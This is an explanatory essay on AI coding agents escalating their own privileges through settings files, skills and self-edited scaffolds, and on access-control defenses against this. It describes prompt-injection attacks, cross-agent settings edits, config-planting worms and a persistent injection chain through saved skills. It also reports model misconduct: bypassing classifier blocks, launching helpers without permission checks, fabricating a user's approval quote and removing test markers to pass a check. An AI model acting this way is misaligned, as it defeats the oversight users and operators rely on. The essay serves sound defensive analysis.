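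Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives some idea of how far a model can be trusted to resist prompt injection. In one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with a single attempt and in 1.0% with 15 attempts. A harder test used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test and made 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 56.9% of attempts succeeded. Filters that inspect what the tools return reduced this to 12.8%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

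Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers rarely get to practice on their exact target. In the runs without filters, Anthropic's safety classifiers redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were against that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

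These tests cover prompt injection in general, so they don't give a success rate for settings edits. Even a low rate matters more for settings edits than for most actions, because one successful edit stays in force through later sessions. If each hostile document had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 documents would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Relying on the model's judgment alone therefore seems unwise when the settings file can be protected by other means.

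### Two agents in one project

Many programmers now use more than one agent on the same project. Kaplan, for example, writes most code with Claude Code and uses Codex for larger rewrites and checking Claude's work. Both agents keep settings and instructions in the project folder.

In September 2025, Rehberger pointed out that one agent could edit another's settings, which he called cross-agent privilege escalation. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) comments that sensible agents had by then locked down their own settings, but running several agents in one environment brought the problem back. Rehberger wrote that one agent could "free" another, and the two could then keep raising each other's privileges.

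Kaplan tested this with Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Each generally refused or was unable to weaken its own settings, but would weaken the other's. Codex's sandbox treated Claude Code's settings as an ordinary project file. Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default at the time, and relied on approval requests and on the model to be cautious. The model treated its own settings as sensitive but didn't reliably do the same for another product's.

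Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Kaplan compares the case to a startup script in PowerShell, a command-line program for Windows. An ordinary process can write the script, and if the user later opens PowerShell as an administrator, the script runs with administrator rights. Similarly, an edit to an agent's settings may have no effect until the user next starts that agent.

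All four premises hold here, since none requires the agent that writes the file to be the one that benefits. This also makes it hard to fix the problem by protecting files one at a time. A project with n agents has n² combinations of a writer and a settings file, and blocking each agent from its own settings closes only n of them. Two agents leave two combinations open, and five leave 20. To close the rest, each vendor would have to know about the settings files of every other product, including ones that don't exist yet.

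A harness that takes no permissions from project files is protected against every writer, so n harnesses need only n changes. Managed settings are therefore the better remedy here, though an administrator has to configure them separately for each agent. Willison himself resolved to run agents in a locked-down container. A container limits what a freed agent can reach, but if two containers share the project folder, they also share the settings files in it.

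An edit that loosens another agent's restrictions is privilege escalation but, strictly speaking, not escalation through a self-authored artifact, because one agent writes the file and a different one uses it. If the second agent then loosens the first one's settings, the first gains authority that nobody granted, through a file it didn't write. The distinction matters little to someone securing a computer, but it does matter when counting cases or deciding which vendor has to fix the flaw.

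### When someone else writes the file

In *CVE-2026-35603*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) examined Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI on Windows for the security company Cymulate. All four read machine-wide settings from a location where any ordinary user could create files, and none restricted access to its folder there or checked who owned a settings file before loading it. Another person with an account on the same computer could therefore write settings that applied to everyone on the machine, took precedence over personal ones, and could include a command to run automatically.

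As a result, a user with few rights could make a command run under the account of anyone who later started the tool, including an administrator. For Codex, the same file could also turn off the sandbox and all approval requests.

This is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, since one user gains another's authority. As in escalation through a self-authored artifact, the harness takes authority from the file and the change takes effect without a new decision. But this case is different because no agent writes anything and the model makes no decision, so better training against prompt injection would not prevent it.

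If a prompt injection caused an agent running under the low-privilege account to write the file, the case would instead be cross-agent escalation between two users' agents, and the low-privilege user might be a victim rather than the attacker.

Anthropic received the report on January 5, 2026, and moved Claude Code's managed settings to a location that neither people nor agents can write to without administrator rights. It warned affected customers beforehand because the move would break existing setups. When Cymulate published its findings on June 17, the other three products were still exposed. Cursor had given no formal verdict, OpenAI's bug-reporting program had marked the report unresolved, and Google had said it would update its documentation.

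In the worm attacks of 2026, malware writes the settings file. Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, malicious software that copies itself, and it spreads through public registries from which programmers download code packages. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes how this worm and a variant called Miasma search a developer's home directory for the settings of at least seven AI coding tools. The worms add a hook that runs the malware whenever a session starts, and they leave existing hooks working so that nothing seems wrong. For tools that read plain-text instructions, they insert text addressed to the model. The malware steals credentials and uses them to spread to the developer's other repositories.

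On the first infected computer, the worm gains little authority by editing the settings, because both it and the hook run with the rights the developer already has. The edit does give the malware persistence, since it now runs again at every session. If a second developer opens an infected repository and the hook runs on that computer, the attacker gains that developer's rights too. This is privilege escalation, but the agent did not raise its own privileges, because the attacker's program wrote the file.

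Suppose the model follows the planted text and runs the malware, which then edits the agent's settings. The agent never used its file-editing tool, but a program it started made the change. This should count as the agent raising its own privileges, because its write access has to include whatever its programs can write. Otherwise a harness could block direct edits to the settings file, let any script make the same edit, and still appear secure.

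Tenable recommends requiring review of changes to agents' settings files. It also recommends recording a content hash of each approved version, so that an automated build stops if the file has changed. Both measures require new approval before a changed file takes effect, whoever wrote it. They protect shared repositories better than personal settings in a home directory, which usually go through no review or build.

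### Changes without an attacker

Rehberger predicted in the post on Kiro that agents would eventually exploit such weaknesses on their own, because they can read their own documentation and learn which settings block them from reaching a goal. Laboratories have since reported related behavior, mostly as rare events during internal use.

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes several cases involving earlier versions of the model:

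- In some cases, the model edited files that it lacked permission to edit.
- In one case, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, twice blocked it from starting a process with elevated permissions.
- In another, it altered a running MCP server in an attempt to change where the server sent data.

The September 2026 card adds three cases from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Fable 5.1:

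- During an outage of the auto-mode classifier, a near-final version wrote a workaround for future outages and saved it as a new skill.
- The model tried to launch a helper agent with its permission checks turned off, and auto mode blocked the attempt.
- The model satisfied a check that required the user's approval by supplying a quotation that the user had never written.

The saved skill comes closest to escalation through a self-authored artifact. The agent wrote a file for later sessions, nobody entitled to approve the wider authority had done so, and the model made the edit on its own judgment. Unlike in the Copilot case, the harness didn't read new permissions from the file. Instead, the skill gave later sessions a way to act without the approval check. Anthropic doesn't report that any later session used it.

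As the invented quotation shows, an agent that relays the user's answer to an approval check can make up that answer. The approval has to reach the harness through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a button that only the user can press.

In these cases, no agent rewrote its own saved settings file to loosen its limits without an attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four categories of behavior: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a token or fee, and getting around limits in a web-fetching tool. It doesn't list such edits as a category. In the web-fetching category, Claude reached pages it otherwise couldn't, but the tool's settings stayed the same.

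Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that changed a local settings file. The search is therefore weak evidence that such edits don't happen.

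The documented behavior was rare. Workarounds like the saved skill appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and plans to launch agents without permission checks appeared in fewer than 0.001%. These figures cover only what an automated monitor caught. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. That is somewhat reassuring, but a permission added to finish a task grants as much access as one added for an attacker, and an attacker could later exploit it through a hostile document the agent reads.

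Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Training can thus make an agent less likely to edit settings to raise its own privileges, but it can't rule this out.

### If the agent already runs as the user

One might object that an agent doesn't escalate its privileges by editing settings within a single account. The agent runs as the user, so the operating system already lets it do everything the user can do, and changing a settings file can't add to that.

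The objection is right about H but leaves out G, since the harness can refuse an action that the operating system would allow. The invoice agent's H included the firm's email account from the start. Before the settings edit, a request to send email would have failed or led to a prompt. Afterward it succeeds, so E has grown while H has stayed the same. Kaplan similarly argues that the boundary an attacker crosses can separate functions as well as user identities. One agent may need approval for actions that another can take freely, even though both run under the same account.

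H can also grow when Codex, inside its sandbox, edits the settings of an agent that runs outside one, because the edit can lead to actions the sandbox would have prevented. The objection doesn't apply to CVE-2026-35603, which involves crossing from one user's account to another's.

The objection does hold for some setups, though. If the user has turned off every confirmation and uses no sandbox, or if the agent can run any script without a prompt or a sandbox, G already includes everything in H, and the agent gains nothing by editing its settings. Locking the settings file then adds very little protection, and the user would do better to reduce H with a sandbox or a separate operating-system account with fewer rights.

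## Self-modifying code and rules the program can rewrite

Self-modifying code, which overwrites its own instructions or generates and runs new ones, is much older than AI agents. Some early computers had no other convenient way to work through a list of numbers, so the program raised the address inside its own "load" instruction on each pass. Programmers later used the technique to save time or memory, and operating systems then restricted it for security reasons. From the 1970s onward, computer scientists also studied what can be proved about a system whose permissions can change. Both lines of work apply to an agent that writes its own skills and settings.

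### Writable or executable, but not both

A computer stores instructions and data in the same memory, both as numbers. If the processor jumps to an address that holds data, it will try to run the data. This can happen after a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more input into an area of memory than the area can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next. An attacker can put instructions in the input, which the program may then run.

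Operating systems now guard against this with a policy called write-or-execute, or W^X. They divide memory into blocks called pages and set permissions for each. Under W^X, a page may be writable or executable, but not both. Input goes into a writable page, so the processor will not run it. Most current processors let the operating system mark pages as non-executable. The name W^X dates from 2003, but the Burroughs 5000, a computer from 1961, already used memory tags to stop data from running as code.

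W^X makes turning data into code a separate step, in which the program asks the operating system to change a page's permissions. The operating system can refuse, but W^X doesn't check whether the code is safe.

Just-in-time compilers routinely generate code and then run it. A web browser, for example, translates a page's JavaScript into machine code while the page is open, because machine code runs faster. In a strict design, the compiler writes the code to a memory page, has the operating system make that page executable and no longer writable, and only then runs the code. Some systems also limit which programs may do this. On a Mac, an app that uses Apple's hardened runtime needs a specific permission, which its code signature covers. A known program may therefore turn its own output into code, but only under controlled conditions.

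### A skills folder under the same rule

By default, the skills folder in Hermes Agent resembles a page that is both writable and executable, because a skill that the agent saves there needs no approval before it loads. A comparable "write-or-load" rule would separate the two permissions:

| In memory | In an agent's harness |
|---|---|
| A page | A skill, script or settings file |
| Write permission | The agent can save to the folder |
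| Execute permission | The harness loads files from the folder |
| The operating system changes a page's permissions | A person or separate program accepts a draft |
| A just-in-time compiler | An agent with permission to write skills |

The agent would save drafts to a folder that the harness never loads from. After review, the user or a separate program would move each accepted skill to an active folder that the agent can't write to. Hermes's optional approval setting has much the same effect, as long as the agent can't switch it off.

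The comparison is less exact for scripts. When Python runs the invoice agent's ledger script, the processor executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data. No page has to be both writable and executable, so W^X doesn't protect against a harmful script. The harness or the interpreter would have to enforce the rule for files.

The code an agent writes is also much less predictable than a compiler's output. A just-in-time compiler translates source code by fixed rules, and the browser's restrictions on a web page still apply to the compiled code. A skill written by an agent depends on whatever the agent read before writing it. Whoever accepts the skill therefore has to judge what it does as well as who wrote it.

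The comparison fails most seriously because a model also acts on prose. The hardware can mark a memory page as code or data, but nothing marks a sentence as one or the other. The user's request, the skill's instructions and the supplier's PDF all reach the model as text in the same context window. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes declarative text, such as prompts and memories, from executable artifacts, such as functions. The distinction helps in deciding what to run in a sandbox, but it doesn't separate harmless files from dangerous ones. A saved note saying that the firm allows the agent to email suppliers contains no code, yet it may lead the agent to send email.

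A write-or-load rule is still worth having for skills, scripts and settings files. But an agent has to read outside text to do its job, so the harness also has to limit what the agent can do after reading that text.

### The access matrix

Such limits are the subject of access control, and its basic model is the access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or program, and each column for an object, such as a file. The cells list the subject's rights over the object. For the invoice agent, part of the matrix could look like this:

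| | Invoices folder | Ledger | Settings file | Email account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, send |
| Agent | read, write | read, write | read, write | none |

The agent has no right to send email, but it can write to the settings file, from which the harness takes permissions. With M[s, o] for the rights of subject s over object o, the escalation follows from this rule:

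if "write" is in M[s, settings], then enter "send" into M[agent, email]

The agent meets the condition itself, so it can acquire the right.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked when a right can leak in this way. Their systems have a finite list of commands. Each command checks that certain cells hold certain rights and then performs basic operations, such as entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object. A right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it in a cell that didn't have it. They suggested leaving trusted subjects out of the matrix when looking for leaks, since a user may legitimately give the agent a right.

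Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a right leaks. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They represented each square of the tape as a subject and each symbol as a right, and wrote commands that reproduce the machine's moves. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. One right stands for the machine's final state, so it leaks exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts, so none can decide whether a right leaks.

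This result doesn't rule out analyzing a particular harness. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that the question is decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. It is also decidable if no command creates subjects or objects, because the number of possible matrices is then finite. The matrix above has two subjects, four objects and three rights, which makes 24 yes-or-no entries and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible matrices, which a computer can easily check. But an agent that writes skills and starts helper agents keeps adding rows and columns, so this check may no longer be possible.

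A designer can avoid the difficulty by choosing stricter rules. If no command available to the agent can enter a right into any cell, the agent can't cause a leak, so there is no need to search for one. For a settings file, this seems better than allowing flexible changes and trying to predict all their consequences.

### Integrity levels for a settings file

The access matrix records who may write to a file but not which information influenced the writer. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, addressed this in the 1970s with a model that gives each subject and object an integrity level, a measure of how far to trust it. With I for the level, the strict version has two main rules:

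- Subject s may read object o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
- Subject s may write to object o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

A subject may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Suppose the settings file has a high trust level and a supplier's PDF has a low one. An agent at the high level can edit the settings but can't open the PDF, and an agent at the low level can open the PDF but can't edit the settings. Neither agent can copy an instruction from the PDF into the settings, whatever the PDF contains and however the model responds to it.

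The strict rules also get in the way of ordinary work. The firm wants totals from low-integrity PDFs in its ledger, so either the ledger must also have a low level or a trusted program must check each entry first. Biba's more flexible low-water-mark version lets a subject read anything, but the subject's level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The invoice agent could start a session at the high level and change its settings at the user's request, but once it opened the first PDF, it could no longer change them.

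Any skill the agent wrote after that point would have a low level, and a later session that loaded it would drop to the same level. The harness would thus keep a simple form of provenance without analyzing the skill. But almost everything the agent writes would soon have a low level, and someone would have to review a skill and raise its level before a session that needs more authority could use it.

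### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

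The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so nothing in the access matrix prevented the error. The compiler was acting for two parties, and it used authority it held for one to carry out a request from the other. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file and couldn't have given it one for the billing file.

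Capabilities help less with an agent, which picks up file names, addresses and requests from text by many authors. *Conflux* (2026) instead has the system record whose information contributed to an action and limit the action to what those parties are permitted to do. If a supplier's PDF contributed to a settings edit, and the supplier has no right to edit the settings, the system refuses, even if it doesn't recognize the PDF as an attack. But the supplier presumably has no right to edit the firm's ledger either, so the policy needs an exception for the agent's normal work. The system may also refuse a legitimate action if its records don't show which document influenced that action.

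### A mandatory access control framework

Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets limits that individual users and programs can't override. Ordinary file permissions are discretionary, meaning a file's owner can give access to others. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework for agents. SEAgent labels each tool, agent and database with attributes, such as whether its content is trusted and how much harm its actions could do. During a task, it keeps a graph of how information moves between them. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with a list of forbidden patterns.

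One rule blocks the agent from taking moderately or highly sensitive actions after it has received information from an untrusted outside source. This rule resembles Biba's model, which partly inspired the labels. Another rule addresses confused deputies by blocking any path from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool, including a path through a trusted agent.

In tests on AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against an earlier defense called IsolateGPT, and none against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues also used InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection attacks, to which they added attacks through poisoned databases. In those tests, 7% to 80% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded against SEAgent.

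SEAgent impaired performance only modestly in most tests. In one version of API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked only two, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted. In a second version, which used SEAgent's memory component, average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. The gap was larger on tasks that needed two tools, where correctness was 50.0% with SEAgent and 74.4% without it.

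There is much less evidence on confused deputies, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them and relied on a case study. In their example, an untrusted browser agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. SEAgent blocks the request after tracing it back to the browser agent.

All these results depend on accurate labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected, and on a trusted developer supplying the tools. A tool written by the agent doesn't meet the second condition, and if the agent also labels it, a mistake or an injected instruction could affect both the tool and the label. A safer default would be to treat a new tool as sensitive, and its output as untrusted, until someone other than the agent has labeled it.

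SEAgent's policy can also change. When SEAgent prompts the user about a suspicious action, the user can permanently allow that pattern, which adds a rule that takes priority over the existing ones. This is reasonable if only the user can make that choice, but an agent that can write to the policy database could add the same exception itself.

### Authority that may only shrink

Another way to limit changes is to let an agent pass on or keep authority but never add to it. If a parent agent delegates to a child, the rule is

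scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) describes constraints of this kind as already established. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), a coordinating agent is allowed to summarize confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to an internal destination. It can create a helper that formats the summaries and sends them only to the user. If it tries to create a helper that can also send them to an outside web service, the system blocks the helper before it starts.

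Delegation must also limit duration and budget. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a child's permission can't outlast its parent's, and the combined budgets of children running at once can't exceed what the parent has left. If a helper needs wider authority, an independent authority has to issue a new grant. Cryptography can enforce part of this. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) uses access tokens that gain a restriction with each delegation and become invalid if an earlier restriction is removed. The model can still propose a plan that needs wider access, but the innermost layer of the harness blocks it.

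Shi and colleagues apply the idea to a single agent over time and call the result monotonic confinement. Progent's solver check produces a sequence of policies with

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

until someone approves an expansion. Swapping one permission for another counts as an expansion, even if the new policy is no longer than the old one. An organization can also set a fixed policy above the ones the model writes, and the model can't restore a call that the fixed policy forbids. (The word "monotonic" has another meaning in older work. In *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models* (2010), delegation is monotonic if the party that passes on a permission also keeps it.)

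Lin and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues' paper when they discuss agents that widen their permissions in small steps, each too minor to fail a check. They describe monotonic confinement as a problem that the paper formalized, but in the paper it is the guarantee that prevents this widening.

The guarantee is consistent with the 1976 result because Progent compares two policies at a time instead of predicting every policy the agent might reach. Its solver can make this comparison because the rules have a restricted form. *The Same Zero* (2026) distinguishes this proven property from the policy's content, which remains a design choice. If the first policy is too broad, confinement only prevents it from getting broader without approval.

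A(P) identifies each call only by a tool's name and inputs, so an agent that can rewrite the tool behind a permitted name can expand the call's effects without changing A(P). For example, the invoice agent could edit its ledger script to send a copy of each row elsewhere, then keep calling it under the same name. Tying each permission to a hash of the script's contents would help, because the harness could then treat an edited script as a new tool that needs approval.

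*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) makes a related argument about agents that change during use. An agent may start to need different permissions, for example because someone has replaced a tool with one that also reports to a remote server. If the harness grants whatever the agent now needs, an attacker who alters the agent can also expand its permissions. The paper proposes a fixed limit on permissions, regardless of what the agent needs. This limit can't depend on the manifest, because the agent's needs can change while the manifest stays the same.

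### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Some research agents edit their own scaffold, the code that gives the model its tools, prompts and working methods. The theoretical model for such systems is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine starts with a program that solves problems, a program that searches for proofs, a utility function that measures how well it is doing, and axioms about its hardware, code and environment. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite would give it higher expected utility than continuing to search.

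This condition is demanding, but it doesn't guarantee security by itself. A proof depends on its axioms, which may be wrong about the world. A safeguard is also protected only to the extent that the utility function favors keeping it. If the function counted only filed invoices, a proof could justify removing the approval prompt for email.

Nobody has been able to use the method for practical agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that without restrictive assumptions it is impossible to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool might seem useful but confuse a model that learned to work differently. Their system, the DGM, tests changes instead of proving that they will help.

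The DGM started with one coding agent, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system selected an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studied records of its own test performance, proposed an improvement and made the change in its own code. The new version then tried a set of programming tasks, and it entered the archive if it could still edit code. The underlying language model stayed the same.

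After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Some changes were new editing tools, and others were working methods, such as making several attempts and choosing the best.

These gains seem to carry over to other tests. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, without having practiced on it. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and found no sign of malicious behavior. But in a side experiment on reducing false claims about tool use, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the check relied on, while the false claims continued. A change that makes the system worse can therefore pass a test if it also hides the evidence.

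The DGM couldn't edit its archive or its method for selecting agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for modifying the agent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task. There may therefore be no finished version to test beforehand.

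### When a safeguard is part of the editable code

Lin and colleagues argue that a safeguard inside the code an agent can edit becomes a target of optimization. Suppose a system keeps whichever version of the invoice agent files the most invoices per hour. The check for duplicate invoices takes time and sometimes makes the agent stop to ask the user a question. A version without the check files more invoices, so the system keeps it. This happens because the score reflects the time lost to the check but not the harm the check prevents. It requires neither an attacker nor any intent by the agent to remove the safeguard.

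The process can also be gradual. Lin and colleagues calculate that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation would compound to about 40% after 50 generations, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395. They didn't measure this rate, and there is no reason to expect it to be constant. Small losses can still accumulate, so a reviewer should compare a new version with a much older one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

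The argument is sound when its conditions are met, but they aren't always. The score could include safety, for instance by deducting heavily for each duplicate payment, so that a version without the check would score lower. This works only for harms that the designers can anticipate and measure. An ordinary agent such as Hermes also doesn't generate thousands of versions and keep the highest scorer. It may still drop a check that slows it down, but the pressure to do so is probably weaker and less consistent.

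The main reply is that the safeguard can be kept outside the editable code. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend putting critical limits outside the reach of the optimization process, which they compare to hardware memory protection. One of the two agent frameworks they tested already holds each change until the user consents. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. W^X works for the same reason. An ordinary program can request a change to a page's permissions, but the operating system controls the record of those permissions.

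This reply seems to refute the argument as stated. It also weakens a broader claim by Lin and colleagues, that a self-evolving agent has no fixed component for a defense to rely on. Whether an agent has one is a design choice, and the DGM is a counterexample because its agents couldn't edit the selection process. For an agent that writes skills, the fixed component could be a harness whose settings the agent can't edit.

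But moving the check isn't enough if the agent still controls the evidence the check uses. In the DGM side experiment, the agent defeated the check by removing markers from its own output, without having to edit the check. A harness has the same weakness if it relies on a log that the agent writes or on a skill's own account of what it did. The harness should itself record tool calls, file changes and network connections where the agent can't edit the records.

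The fixed part will also need updates, because a rule that covers every current tool may miss a tool the agent writes next month. An agent could help draft the new rule, but someone else has to approve and install it, or the safeguard will again be code the agent can edit.

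## Whether a tool is safer because the agent wrote it

A skill that an agent writes for itself has an advantage over a downloaded one, because no stranger published it. The attackers who compromised marketplace skills in February 2026 to steal credentials couldn't have reached a user whose agent wrote all its skills from scratch. Some designs treat whatever the agent writes as safe, which Lin and colleagues call self-referential trust. In the version of Hermes Agent they examined, a security scanner inspected skills from online collections but by default skipped the ones the agent had written.

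The case for skipping them rests on intent. The agent works for the user, so it has no reason to write a harmful tool. Even if that is true, the tool can go wrong in three ways:

- The agent writes an honest but flawed tool. The invoice script might build a file path from the supplier's name without checking it, so that an odd name makes it save a PDF outside the Invoices folder.
- The agent reuses a sound tool where it doesn't fit. A script written for domestic suppliers might copy only the number from each total, so that a bill for 900 Swiss francs enters the ledger as 900 dollars.
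- Hostile text shapes what the agent writes. A supplier's PDF might present an extra step, such as sending a copy of each bill to an outside address, as normal practice. The agent then writes that step into the skill.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Ordinary testing can find the unchecked path, but it will miss the currency problem if every test invoice is in dollars. Someone therefore has to check the tool again when its use changes. The extra step may pass every functional test because the skill still files invoices correctly. To catch it, a reviewer has to ask why the step is there and what the agent read before adding it.

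Whether a tool is flawed or was misused depends partly on its description. If the description limits the skill to invoices in dollars, the agent misused it on the Swiss bill, but if the description covers invoices without specifying a currency, the script has a bug.

### Agents reusing tools they built

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of flawed and misused tools in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They wrote 25 test cases, each with two tasks and aimed at a known type of software weakness. The first task was harmless, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a chance to build and save a tool. The second looked much the same but carried a possible security problem, such as an archive whose contents could end up outside the intended folder. A safe agent would check for this before extracting anything.

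Shao and colleagues ran the cases on eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the follow-up task safely and, if not, whether the saved tool was at fault or the agent had applied a secure tool without the necessary checks.

| Model | Unsafe cases | Flaw in the saved tool | Unsafe use of a secure tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
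| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Mean | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The two causes contributed almost equally. (The paper's introduction gives the unsafe rate as "over 76%", but 76% is the highest figure in its own table.)

The ranking of the models means little. Each of the 25 cases is worth four percentage points, so only five cases separate the best model from the worst. The model that scored best also served as the judge. All eight models are old, and newer ones may write more careful code.

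The test also doesn't show that saving a tool causes the problem, since an agent that wrote fresh code for the follow-up task might leave out the same check. But a flaw in a saved tool repeats when the tool is reused, and the model has little chance to notice the mistake in later sessions because it doesn't normally reread a script before running it.

Shao and colleagues added five cases written by hand to show the risks in more realistic settings. In one, an agent built a tool that removed personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number. When the agent reused the tool on medical data, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient. No test on customer data would have caught this. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before the agent saves it, and having a second model check it again whenever the agent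 reuses it in a new context. They didn't test either measure, but the medical case calls for the check at reuse.

Many skills contain only instructions and no code. Shao and colleagues' experiments on memory are closer to that case and, unlike the tool test, include a baseline. A coding agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its context window, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

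Another agent handled simulated customer service requests for 100 rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until about round 60, when it became much less safe even though nobody had attacked it. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. If an agent wrote that lesson into a skill with no intent to deceive, the skill would still cost the firm money every time it loaded.

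### Tools assembled from other people's code

When an agent builds a tool largely from code it finds online, as Alita does, the user may still think the agent wrote it.

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents notice malicious code in GitHub projects by inserting it into eight popular ones, producing 371 samples. They gave each sample to six models as text and asked them to turn it into a tool. Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, 27 (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one.

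The models refused far more malicious projects when the prompt told them to assess the project's safety and refuse if they found it unsafe. Qwen3-235B then refused 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. So these two models could detect most of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unless told to. The instruction is worth including in any harness that lets an agent build tools from outside code, though both models still accepted about three in ten malicious samples. Its value also depends on how many harmless projects it causes a model to refuse.

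### How one session's injection becomes a lasting one

A prompt injection normally works only while the hostile text is in the model's context window. The agent may do damage in that session, but the next one starts without the text. This changes if the agent can write skills:

1. On Monday, the agent reads a hostile PDF while filing invoices and takes a sentence in it for part of the firm's procedure.
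2. It saves the procedure as a skill and includes the hostile step in its own words.
3. The session ends, and the PDF leaves the context window. If the agent had saved nothing, the injection would end here too.
4. On Friday, a harmless invoice arrives. The model loads the skill because the description matches, and follows the added step along with the rest.

A filter that inspects incoming documents won't catch the attack on Friday, because that session contains no hostile document. Deleting the PDF or starting a new session doesn't help. The user has to find the altered skill, which may be hard if the skill doesn't record where each step came from. Friday's session may also have access to accounts that Monday's didn't, or it may be a scheduled job that runs with nobody watching. According to Lin and colleagues, hostile content can also look more ordinary after an agent has rewritten it as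 a skill.

Even a small chance of this can matter more than a larger chance of immediate harm. Let p be the probability that a hostile PDF makes the agent misbehave once, and q the probability that it gets a harmful step into a skill that later runs n times. The expected number of harmful actions is p from the direct attack and qn from the skill. If q is a tenth of p and the skill runs 100 times, then

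qn = (p/10) × 100 = 10p

so the skill causes ten times as much expected harm, assuming that each harmful action does equal damage and nobody removes the step.

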